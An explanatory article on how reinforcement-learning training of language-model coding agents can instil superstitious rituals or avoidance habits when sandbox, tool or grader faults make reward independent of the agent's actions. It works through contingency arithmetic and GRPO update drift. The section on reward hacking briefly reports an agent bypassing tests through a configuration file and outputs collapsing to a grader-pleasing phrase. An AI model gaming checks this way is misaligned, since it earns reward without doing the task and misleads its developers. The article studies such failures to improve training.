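# Superstitious policies learned from reward that does not depend on the agent's actions

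## What contingency and superstition mean for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a superstitious policy is a learned rule of behaviour that favours or avoids an action as if the action affected reward when it does not. The term dates to the 1940s, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, described hungry birds that developed odd routines while a timer fed them regardless of what they did. Language models may develop similar routines. Companies now train them as agents that run commands and edit files, and the training environments sometimes break, so that success or failure no longer depends on what the model does. Psychologists have studied such outcomes in animals and people for decades, but few studies have measured superstition directly in language models, and most claims about it are based on the mathematics of training or on analogy.

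### From a task to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting its text to tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, software runs the command and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give notation for this loop in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which holds the task and every action and observation so far. It draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, the rule, stored in the model's weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment returns a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or runs out of turns. A checker scores the whole sequence only after the loop ends,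 with a single number called the reward. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is a rollout.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent on programming tasks at Amazon. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Over many turns it runs commands and edits files. When it stops, the trainer extracts the edits as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a separate sandbox and runs the project's tests there. The test results determine the reward. Such rollouts are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

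To turn the scores into a change of weights, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents. The trainer launches a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting state, as *ROSE* (2026) lays out, and waits for each to receive its reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage for each rollout, meaning how much better that rollout scored than the group's average:

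$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and receive a reward of 1, while the other six fail and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text of the passing rollouts more probable and the text of the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Some teams calculate the advantage with a different baseline. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, chose Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

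GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, as Zhang points out. The training software in *Orchard* (2026) masks out tool outputs, so the update acts only on text the agent wrote. Within that text, though, the command that found the bug gets the same credit as a command that accomplished nothing. This is usually tolerable in a sound environment, because a useless command appears in both failed and successful rollouts, and the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over many updates.

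Rising reward is a poor guide to the quality of single steps. When Zhu and colleagues trained a language model on DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming benchmark, its reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of its individual steps, scored by unit tests, fell by 0.097. Their other experiments suggest that much of the gain came from better recovery after mistakes, so the result is not evidence of superstition.

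### Contingency, with two worked examples

Whether an action matters to reward depends on two probabilities. The contingency of an action is the chance of reward after the action minus the chance of reward without it:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no action})$$

A positive value means that the action helps, a negative value that it hurts, and zero that it makes no difference.

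In an example with invented numbers, an agent produces 200 rollouts on one task, and in half of them it runs the project's tests before submitting the patch. Running the tests raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%.

| Before submitting, the agent | Rollouts | Rewarded | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran the tests | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| did not run the tests | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The contingency is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. If the step is instead listing the same directory a second time, and the success rate is 55% with or without it, the contingency is 0.

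| Before submitting, the agent | Rollouts | Rewarded | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| listed the directory again | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| did not list it again | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The contingency is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0. Overall success is 110 out of 200 in both examples, so a reader could not tell them apart from a graph of average reward. Looking only at successful rollouts would not help either, because 55 of the 110 here contain the repeated listing, and the reward followed it in every one.

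*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) distinguishes contiguity from contingency. Contiguity involves only the probability of the outcome given the act, while contingency also involves the probability of the outcome without the act. A learner that ignores what happens without the act cannot tell an action that causes reward from one that merely precedes it.

GRPO uses both kinds of rollout, because the average it subtracts includes attempts with and without the step. In the test-running example, the average reward is 0.55. Rollouts that ran the tests score 0.15 above it on average, and rollouts that did not score 0.15 below. The contingency is the gap between them, 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation, here about 0.5, increases the gap to about 0.6. For the repeated listing, the gap is zero both before and after the division. *Reward Prediction-Error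 Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural treatment for autism, makes the related point that reward arriving without the target behaviour raises the baseline and so shrinks the learning signal for that behaviour.

The arithmetic assumes that rollouts with the step and rollouts without it are otherwise alike, which may not be true. An agent might run the tests mainly when it already has a promising patch, and the raw difference would then overstate the tests' effect. Zhang constructs an extreme case in which a hidden coin toss gives 0 or 1, the agent's action always happens to match it, and the agent always receives reward. The resulting log is equally consistent with a world in which choosing action 1 over action 0 raises average reward by 0.5 and one in which it lowers average reward by 0.5. The contingency that matters for superstition is the action's effect on reward, which cannot always be determined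 from logs alone.

### What makes a policy superstitious

Contingency can be zero for one action or for all of them. In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, participants pressed buttons to tilt a "malfunctioning" vending machine left or right. One snack dropped with probability 0.2 after its button press and with the same probability when the participant had pressed nothing for a second, so pressing for it had zero contingency. The other snack dropped only if the participant acted, so pressing for it had a contingency of 0.2.

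Reward is noncontingent when its chance is the same whatever the agent does. The term also covers punishment. In agent training, the concern is environment faults, which are failures of the sandbox, tools, reset or grader that the agent did not cause. Some tasks come close to noncontingent success. Yan and colleagues found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, whose tests passed when the patch was empty. Fixing the bug and doing nothing would have earned the same reward, although an edit that broke the program might still have failed. Their check excluded both tasks. They also graded 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions, under varying conditions, and 15 received different verdicts depending on factors such as whether the sandbox could reach the network. Undeserved failure is at least as serious a problem. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026)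 observes that when reward is simply pass or fail, a crashed server has the same effect on the update as a genuine failure.

A superstitious policy can be a ritual, a repeated step or phrase that contributes nothing to the result, such as listing a directory twice before every edit. It can also be an avoidance habit, a learned tendency not to take a helpful action, such as no longer calling a search tool after a few unrelated crashes.

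The word "superstitious" describes how the behaviour was learned. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) summarise Skinner's account as a feedback loop: an accidental pairing of response and reward makes the response more frequent, which makes it more likely to coincide with the next reward. Accidental pairings are common in small groups of rollouts. Suppose four rollouts include the repeated listing and four do not, and each has a 55% chance of success. The two sets will have equal numbers of successes only about 28% of the time. Otherwise, the listing will look helpful or harmful by luck. Whether such accidents grow into a lasting habit depends on the details of the update. A model may also have copied a ritual from human-written text before any reward was involved, so the ritual's presence alone does not establish superstitious learning.

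An agent can act superstitiously without believing that its action causes the reward. Skinner wrote that the bird "behaves as if there were a causal relation", and even people can act in ways that don't match their beliefs. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) had 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 27 healthy volunteers press a key for small sums of money while the contingency changed from block to block. Patients rated the key's influence about as accurately as the volunteers did, yet they pressed more often when the contingency was a weak 0.3. They also pressed more often when it was exactly zero, but that difference was not statistically significant. For a language model, the definition requires only that the policy give an action a higher or lower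 probability than the action's effect on reward warrants. The same model might well describe the action as pointless when asked.

Animal research is relevant because researchers have run controlled experiments since the 1940s on outcomes that do not depend on the subject's actions. The analogy is limited because pigeons and language models learn differently, and because training updates one set of weights from many copies acting in parallel. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 32,000 sandboxes for a single job at DeepSeek.

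### Reward hacking and ordinary noise

Reward hacking can look like superstition from the outside, but an agent that hacks its reward does earn it, by exploiting a flaw. Yan and colleagues report that one of Amazon's earlier agents used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a more confusing case. A language-model grader tended to approve responses with a stock reasoning opener, and after training against it, 94.26% of the outputs had become the phrase "Thought Process:". The phrase did bring reward, so its contingency was well above zero, though someone who read the transcripts without knowing the grader might take it for a ritual.

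Such reward is misdirected because it depends on the action through a fault or wrong label rather than through the action's merit. Misdirected reward can also penalise good work. A checker that accepts "0.5" and rejects "1/2" will teach a preference for decimals, which makes no mathematical difference but earns more reward in that environment. How far a policy follows a misdirected reward depends partly on the size of the contingency. In controlled arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", but the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

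Under ordinary noise, reward still depends partly on the action. A noisy grader fails some correct answers and passes some wrong ones, but it passes correct answers more often. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarise a grader by Youden's index, $J$, which is the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. This is the contingency formula with "giving a correct answer" as the action. A grader that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. For a simplified model of GRPO, they derive that accuracy improves whenever $J$ is positive, though more slowly as $J$ shrinks, and deteriorates when $J$ is negative. When $J$ is zero, the policy drifts without direction. They found the same boundary at $J = 0$ when they trained a small language model on Python tasks.

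Real models can learn from surprisingly noisy rewards, but some tolerate less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the simple theory predicts slow learning at worst.

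An environment fault can act as ordinary noise or as noncontingent reward, depending on which rollouts it affects. In an audit of early training, the KwaiKAT Team found that roughly 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure attributable to the sandbox. Not every such failure changes the reward, but suppose crashes made a random 16% of rollouts fail. In the test-running example, the chance of reward would fall from 70% to about 59% with the tests and from 40% to about 34% without them. The contingency would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.25, and training would still favour running the tests. If the crashes instead hit every rollout on 16% of the tasks, every action on those tasks would have zero contingency, while the average reward for the whole run could be the same.

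## How environment faults break the link between action and reward

An environment fault can weaken or remove the dependence of reward on an action, but it can also make reward depend on an action that should not affect it. Faults can occur at every stage of a rollout.

### From sandbox to grade

A coding rollout begins when the trainer requests a sandbox. The cluster then finds a machine with room, fetches the task's image (a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs) and starts it. During one Amazon training campaign, Yan and colleagues logged about 40,000 sandbox failures in 453,000 attempts, nearly all because a cluster service that vets new sandboxes was unreachable. Their trainer retried the failures it detected. If it had scored each failed start as zero, those rollouts would have had no text to penalise, but the zeros would still have lowered the group's average and made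 the other rollouts look better than they were.

An environment that starts only partly built is harder to spot than one that fails to start. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from Huawei, lists incomplete project builds among the faults that disconnected reward from the agent's behaviour. It also reports timings for 3,699 rollouts. Sandbox setup typically took 8 seconds, but the slowest 1% of setups took more than four and a half minutes. Grading typically took 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. A time limit that suits the typical rollout will therefore cut off some rollouts whose only problem is a slow machine or a long test suite.

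Once the agent is working, its tools can return false information. Yan and colleagues found that an earlier version of Amazon's sandbox software could report a failed command as a success. They reproduced the error in all 200 deliberate trials, but their records don't show how often it occurred in training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes worst cases in which a single sandbox error left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

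Stale data can mislead an agent more subtly. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, imagines a sales agent that works with a simulated customer database. Under heavy load, the database returns records that are minutes old. The agent makes a sensible decision based on them, receives a penalty, and learns to send routine emails instead of updating the sales pipeline. Auriel W gives no measurements, so the example illustrates the problem but isn't evidence that a model learned this behavior.

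Auriel W also gives the example of an environment that does not fully reset, so the model is rewarded or punished for things it did not do in the current episode. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this problem by reusing grading sandboxes after a standard reset of the project's files and planting leftovers in some of them. Of 787 gradings, 64 were wrong, including all 60 that followed deliberate contamination. None were wrong when they also compared the sandbox with a record of its original state and restored or discarded it if the two differed.

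Grading can also be faulty. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that reran tests three times and discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming problems, because their results were inconsistent. Other results are repeatable but depend on the machine. Yan and colleagues checked 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks and found 115 (4.8%) on which the known correct patch passed or failed depending on conditions such as network access. Another 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 gigabytes but passed with 16. In another incident, the trainer had omitted a time limit, so the grader used its default of 300 seconds and failed correct patches whose tests needed longer. One defective grading sandbox produced four undeserved zeros before it was removed.

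The task itself may also have faults that repairing the sandbox won't fix. Its tests may check for something that isn't in the description, or its answer key may be wrong.

### Faults that strike all rollouts alike

Suppose that a fault strikes a fraction $q$ of rollouts, whatever the agent does in them. Let $p_1$ be the chance of reward after an action in a sound environment and $p_0$ the chance without it. When the fault strikes, it overrides the real result and pays reward with probability $b$. A crash that always counts as a failure has $b = 0$. The contingency becomes

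$$[(1-q)\,p_1 + qb] - [(1-q)\,p_0 + qb] = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The term $qb$ cancels, so the contingency is multiplied by $1 - q$ regardless of how often faulted rollouts are rewarded. Take the earlier example in which running the tests raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, and suppose a fault affects 20% of rollouts. If every faulted rollout counts as a failure, the two chances fall to 32% and 56%. If faulted rollouts are instead rewarded at random 55% of the time, the chances become 43% and 67%. The contingency falls from 0.30 to 0.24 in both cases. In the second case, average reward stays at 55%, as it was before the fault, so a graph of average reward would not show the fault.

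The factor $1 - q$ is also Youden's index $J$ for a grader that is accurate apart from this fault, since it fails correct answers at rate $q(1-b)$ and passes wrong ones at rate $qb$. A fault that reverses the verdict lowers $J$ by twice as much, to $1 - 2q$, because it adds $q$ to both error rates. Gupta and Joshi note that the learning signal is multiplied by exactly $J$ when the trainer only subtracts the group's average, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces another factor.

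Training under such faults should therefore be slower but still favour the right actions, as it did in most of the noisy-reward experiments described earlier. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed across groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is plausibly because an isolated error changes how rollouts rank within their group, and GRPO learns from that comparison.

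Few faults are completely independent of what the agent does. Suppose every tool call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing the sandbox and voiding the rollout. The chance of a crash doesn't depend on which tool the agent chose, but crashes void about 2% of rollouts with 20 calls and 9.5% of rollouts with 100 calls. A careful agent that rereads its edits and reruns its tests therefore loses more reward to crashes than a hasty one. Time limits penalise long rollouts even more strongly. This follows from arithmetic alone, and none of these teams reports measuring whether it shortened their agents' work.

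### Tasks that always fail or always pass

Reward is fully noncontingent when every rollout on a task receives the same result, whether success or failure. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader mistakenly applied the reference patch, so the result did not depend on the agent's work.

Undeserved failure appears to be much more common, judging from audits of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

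| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of implementation and reject other working solutions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that names its function something else fails with an import error. In another task, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

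The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

Some of these tasks only look impossible. An agent could pass the first by guessing the function's name, or by remembering it if the model had read the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a particular release of the software had introduced it. Whether the reward for a broken task is noncontingent or misdirected can therefore change as the model changes. It is noncontingent if the model cannot produce the required name, but misdirected if the model sometimes can, because the reward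 then favours memory or lucky guessing over a sound repair.

OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding about 30% of the tasks broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Some tasks instead had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this to be true of 9.4% of tasks, and the agents 4.1%. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of problems that agents solve at the command line. With the defects repaired, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents.

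Expert-written mathematics benchmarks have similar faults. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that reasons correctly will fail any problem whose answer key is wrong.

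These benchmarks test finished models, and developers are not meant to train on them. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that they are still informative about training, because FrontierMath received hours of expert attention per problem and so is probably better made than the typical training environment. The essay describes its main hypotheses as speculative, and companies' private environments could be better or worse than public benchmarks. Developers can also discard training tasks that no rollout solves, whereas benchmarks keep such tasks because they look difficult.

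A low success rate does not show whether a task is broken or just hard. Du and colleagues had a model attempt each task in a large pool four times. The model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four on 13.4%. Many of the unsolved tasks were presumably sound but too hard for that model. While a task remains too hard, nothing the model tries changes its reward, much as if the grader were broken. Unlike a broken task, a hard one will reward the right actions once the model becomes capable of them.

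### Faults that strike one action

A fault can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search tool succeeds 80% of the time when its server works, and the best alternative, reading files one by one, succeeds 70% of the time. If server faults cause 15% of the rollouts that use the tool to be scored as failures, its success rate in training falls to 0.85 × 80% = 68%, below the alternative's 70%. The table compares this with other faults on the same task.

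| Environment | Reward with the tool | Reward with the alternative | Contingency of choosing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 70% | +0.10 |
| Faults void 15% of all rollouts | 68% | 59.5% | +0.085 |
| Every rollout fails | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Faults void 15% of tool rollouts only | 68% | 70% | −0.02 |

The tool earns 68% in both the second row and the last, so its success rate alone is not enough to predict whether training will favour it. The alternative's success rate also matters. The tool keeps most of its lead when the fault affects everything, but when the fault affects only the tool, training pushes the model towards the worse method.

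The tool does worse than the alternative once the fault rate exceeds $1 - p_{\text{alt}}/p_{\text{tool}}$, where $p_{\text{alt}}$ and $p_{\text{tool}}$ are the two success rates without faults. The threshold is 12.5% in this example, but it would be only 2.8% if the tool's success rate without faults were 72%. Methods with a small advantage are therefore the easiest to lose, and many good engineering habits may have only a small advantage on any single task.

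Strictly speaking, reward in this example does depend on the agent's actions. In the faulty environment, choosing the tool lowers the chance of reward by 2 percentage points, so a policy that abandons the tool is adapting correctly to its training conditions. But the reward reinforces a behavior that is a mistake in deployment, where the server works and avoiding the tool lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points.

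By contrast, avoiding a tool because of a few unrelated crashes is a superstition. The two habits could look identical in a finished model, but with more rollouts, accidental pairings between a tool and crashes tend to average out, while the evidence against the unreliable tool becomes stronger.

Yan and colleagues found a fault of this kind in an earlier version of Amazon's file editor, which read at most 2,000 lines of a file. In their tests, 408 edits to longer files discarded 655,315 lines. An agent that changed the same files with a plain shell command would have avoided the damage. The team triggered the defect deliberately, so the figures do not show how often it occurred during training. Auriel W's stale database works in a similar way, because an agent is penalised if it acts on the sales records but not if it sends routine emails.

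The clearest published case comes from testing rather than training. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task that some models begin by installing several large Python libraries. This works with generous memory limits, but under strict limits the sandbox runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models avoid this failure by writing the mathematics from scratch. Reinforcement learning under the strict limits would probably discourage installing libraries, although Anthropic did not train a model this way. That lesson would be useful if users' machines have equally little memory, but could be a bad one if they have more.

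Some action-specific faults make an action look better than it is. Auriel W mentions environments that return a default value instead of an error when a call to an outside service times out. The model then learns that the call always succeeds immediately, and it never learns to retry.

### How often sandboxes fail

The KwaiKAT Team gives the most detailed figures on sandbox faults during training. Training of its earlier model, KAT-Coder-V2, often crashed or improved slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. It then audited a sample of early rollouts and found the sandbox failures already mentioned in roughly 16% of them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* traces many of these failures to two causes. The first was that the disks on the sandbox machines were about 95% full at peak times, so the machines were almost constantly deleting old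 files, and the slowdown caused timeouts that voided 6–7% of rollouts. The second was that some system settings overrode others when a sandbox started, which effectively flipped the reward on another 6–7% of samples.

After repairs, each problem affected fewer than 1% of cases, and the overall error rate fell below 2%. Training collapsed about a tenth as often. This is good evidence that sandbox faults can disrupt language model training, although the before-and-after comparison had no control group. The team also made other changes for the new model, including a new layer of software between the model and its tools, so the repairs may not account for the whole improvement. The team did not look for rituals or avoidance habits.

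Du and colleagues measured lower rates of infrastructure failure, which varied with the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. On the same underlying sandbox system, these failures ended 7.1% of rollouts with one harness, 6.4% with another and 2.4% with a third. Timeouts were the most common failure with the first harness, and failed set-ups were the most common with the second. The trainer left these rollouts out of the update, so the model should not have learned anything directly from them. In a separate diagnostic run, a failure in setting up the tasks meant that only 60 of 172 rollouts reached grading. Average validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150 as a result, which looked like the model getting worse.

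A fault rate can overstate the damage to reward, because some of the affected rollouts would have failed anyway. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with strict memory and processor limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was not statistically significant. Most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Removing the limits cut errors to 0.5% and raised success by 6 percentage points over the strict setting, partly because agents could then use methods that need a lot of memory.

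A low overall fault rate can also hide a serious fault. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that an environment failing more than 5% of the time needs repair before anyone blames the model. In the search-tool example, suppose that a third of rollouts use the tool and 15% of those are voided. That is 5% of all rollouts, which does not exceed the threshold but is enough to make training favour the worse method. To detect this, a developer would have to count faults separately for rollouts that use each tool, and none of these teams has published such a breakdown.

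## What a training update does with reward that carries no information

When a fault makes reward independent of the agent's actions, the trainer still turns the rewards into advantages and changes the weights. Averaged over every rollout the policy could have produced, those changes cancel exactly. But a real run samples only a limited number of rollouts, so some of the change remains and can build up into a preference that nothing in the task supports.

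### Why the average push is zero

GRPO and PPO both belong to a family called policy-gradient methods, which try to raise the expected reward $E[R]$ by adjusting the weights $\theta$. The direction of steepest increase is

$$\nabla_\theta E[R] = E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The trainer estimates the right-hand side by drawing actions, observing their rewards and averaging. If $R$ is independent of $a$, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

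$$E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\big] = E[R]\cdot E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\big] = E[R]\cdot 0 = 0$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1:

$$E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Raising one action's probability lowers the total probability of the others. The policy draws common actions more often than rare ones, but each draw changes a common action's log-probability less. When reward does not depend on the action, these two effects balance on average. This holds for punishment as well as reward, and for any average level of either, so subtracting a fixed baseline from $R$ does not change the result.

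### Why a single run moves anyway

The smallest case has two actions. Suppose an agent either lists a directory a second time, with probability $p$, or does not. A single adjustable number $\theta$, called a logit, sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $\theta = 0$ means $p = 0.5$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ if the agent lists the directory and $-p$ if it does not. With learning rate $h$ and $N$ rollouts per update, the logit changes by

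$$\Delta\theta = \frac{h}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - m)(a_i - p)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ contains the repeated listing and 0 if not, and $m$ is the average reward. If reward is independent of the listing, this change has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta\theta) = \frac{h^2 s^2\,p(1-p)}{N}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The logit therefore takes a random walk. No step has a preferred direction, but the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

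If $h = 0.1$ and a coin toss decides each reward, then $s = 0.5$. Starting from $p = 0.5$ with one rollout per update, each step has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. If $p(1-p)$ is treated as constant, 1,000 updates give a standard deviation of $0.025 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.79$. A run that ends one standard deviation above the start has $p \approx 0.69$, and one that ends one below has $p \approx 0.31$. With 64 rollouts per update, the steps are an eighth as large, and one standard deviation takes $p$ only to about 0.52. The example shows how the spread depends on batch size and the number of updates, but 0.69 is not a forecast for any real model, because learning rates for language models are far smaller and act on billions of weights at once.

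The steps shrink as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A typical one-rollout update moves $p$ by about 0.6 percentage points at $p = 0.5$, by 0.14 points at $p = 0.9$ and by 0.005 points at $p = 0.99$. This is partly because $\theta$ barely changes when an agent that almost always lists the directory does so again, and partly because the curve relating $\theta$ to $p$ is flat near its ends. A policy that drifts close to either end therefore stays there for a long time, although the reward favors neither action. It also rarely tries the other action, so it recovers slowly even if that action would help.

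*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result about entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. For a two-action policy under random reward, an update lowers entropy on average when the probability of either action is between 0.176 and 0.824, and raises it outside that range. The same boundaries follow from the random walk above. Noise therefore tends to turn an even split into a preference, but on average makes a very lopsided policy slightly more even.

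A real contingency eventually overcomes this drift. If listing the directory changes the chance of reward by $\Delta P$, the average step is $h\,p(1-p)\,\Delta P$. These steps add up in proportion to the number of updates, while drift grows with the square root of that number. In the example, with $p$ near 0.5, the accumulated push equals one standard deviation of drift after about $1/\Delta P^2$ rollouts. That is about 11 rollouts for a contingency of 0.30, as in the earlier test-running example, and 2,500 for a contingency of 0.02. Over a short run, a habit that helps only slightly is therefore hard to tell from a useless one, even in a sound environment.

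Developers of game-playing agents have met this problem in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes training teams of agents for a three-a-side sports game. Teammates share each reward, and a goal by one team brings a penalty for the other, so an agent is often rewarded or punished for what other players did. The developers considered such agents "susceptible to superstition" and increased the batch size to prevent it. They also blocked the agents from choosing actions that were impossible at that moment. Before that, training with penalties was unstable and led to agents that took no action.

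The remark on batch size is brief, and the developers report no comparison between sizes. The variance formula only partly supports it. A batch 64 times as large cuts the drift in each update by a factor of 8, but a fixed number of rollouts then allows only a sixty-fourth as many updates. At the same learning rate, total drift falls by a factor of 64, and so does learning from a real contingency. The ratio of learning to drift depends on the total number of rollouts, so larger batches help most when a team uses them to collect more data.

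### One reward for every step

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a reward that is high or low by chance raises or lowers the probability of every step, useful or not.

Suppose a rollout contains 20 separate two-way choices, each starting at 50%, and a coin toss decides the reward. The probabilities for each choice then follow their own random walk. After 1,000 single-rollout updates with the settings above, about six of the 20 choices will have moved outside the range from 0.31 to 0.69, and about one outside the range from 0.17 to 0.83. (These estimates treat $p(1-p)$ as constant, which slightly overstates the more extreme shifts.) The finished agent's transcripts would show several apparent habits that arose by chance.

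Useless steps drift in sound environments too. The size of the drift depends on $s$, the spread of the final reward, whether that spread comes from coin tosses or from the quality of other steps in the rollout. Noncontingent reward does extra harm because it lets useful steps drift as well. In a sound environment, consistent reinforcement maintains the habit of running tests. If a fault removes that reinforcement, the habit can drift as freely as a useless step.

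Some steps that look useless affect reward indirectly. A model's output depends on the text it has already written, so a stock phrase such as "let me check this carefully" may change what it does next. If so, reward depends on the phrase, even though the phrase adds nothing to the patch.

The example also treats each choice as having its own logit, but a language model produces all its choices from one shared set of weights, so a change made on one task can appear on others. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and trained it further with random rewards. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted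 of random tokens, every accuracy measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The rewards carried no information and the prompts contained no problem, yet training changed how the model handled real problems that came with a similar instruction. In the best runs the change was useful. The experiment did not test for rituals, but shared weights could carry them from a broken environment to a sound one in the same way. The 68.5% is the best of 32 results, so it shows how far noise can move a model but is weak evidence about the average run.

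### What normalisation changes

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that under random reward, the advantages still average zero after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the expected update is zero until clipping takes effect.

Normalisation changes how far the policy drifts. When a coin toss decides each reward, normalisation roughly doubles the step size, because it rescales a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1. The effect is larger when undeserved rewards are rare. Suppose nothing the agent does can earn reward on some task, but a grader fault passes a random 1% of rollouts. In a group of 16 with one such pass, the passing rollout has an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. Only about 15% of groups contain a pass, but averaged over all groups, the typical advantage is about four times as large as it would be if the trainer only subtracted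 the mean.

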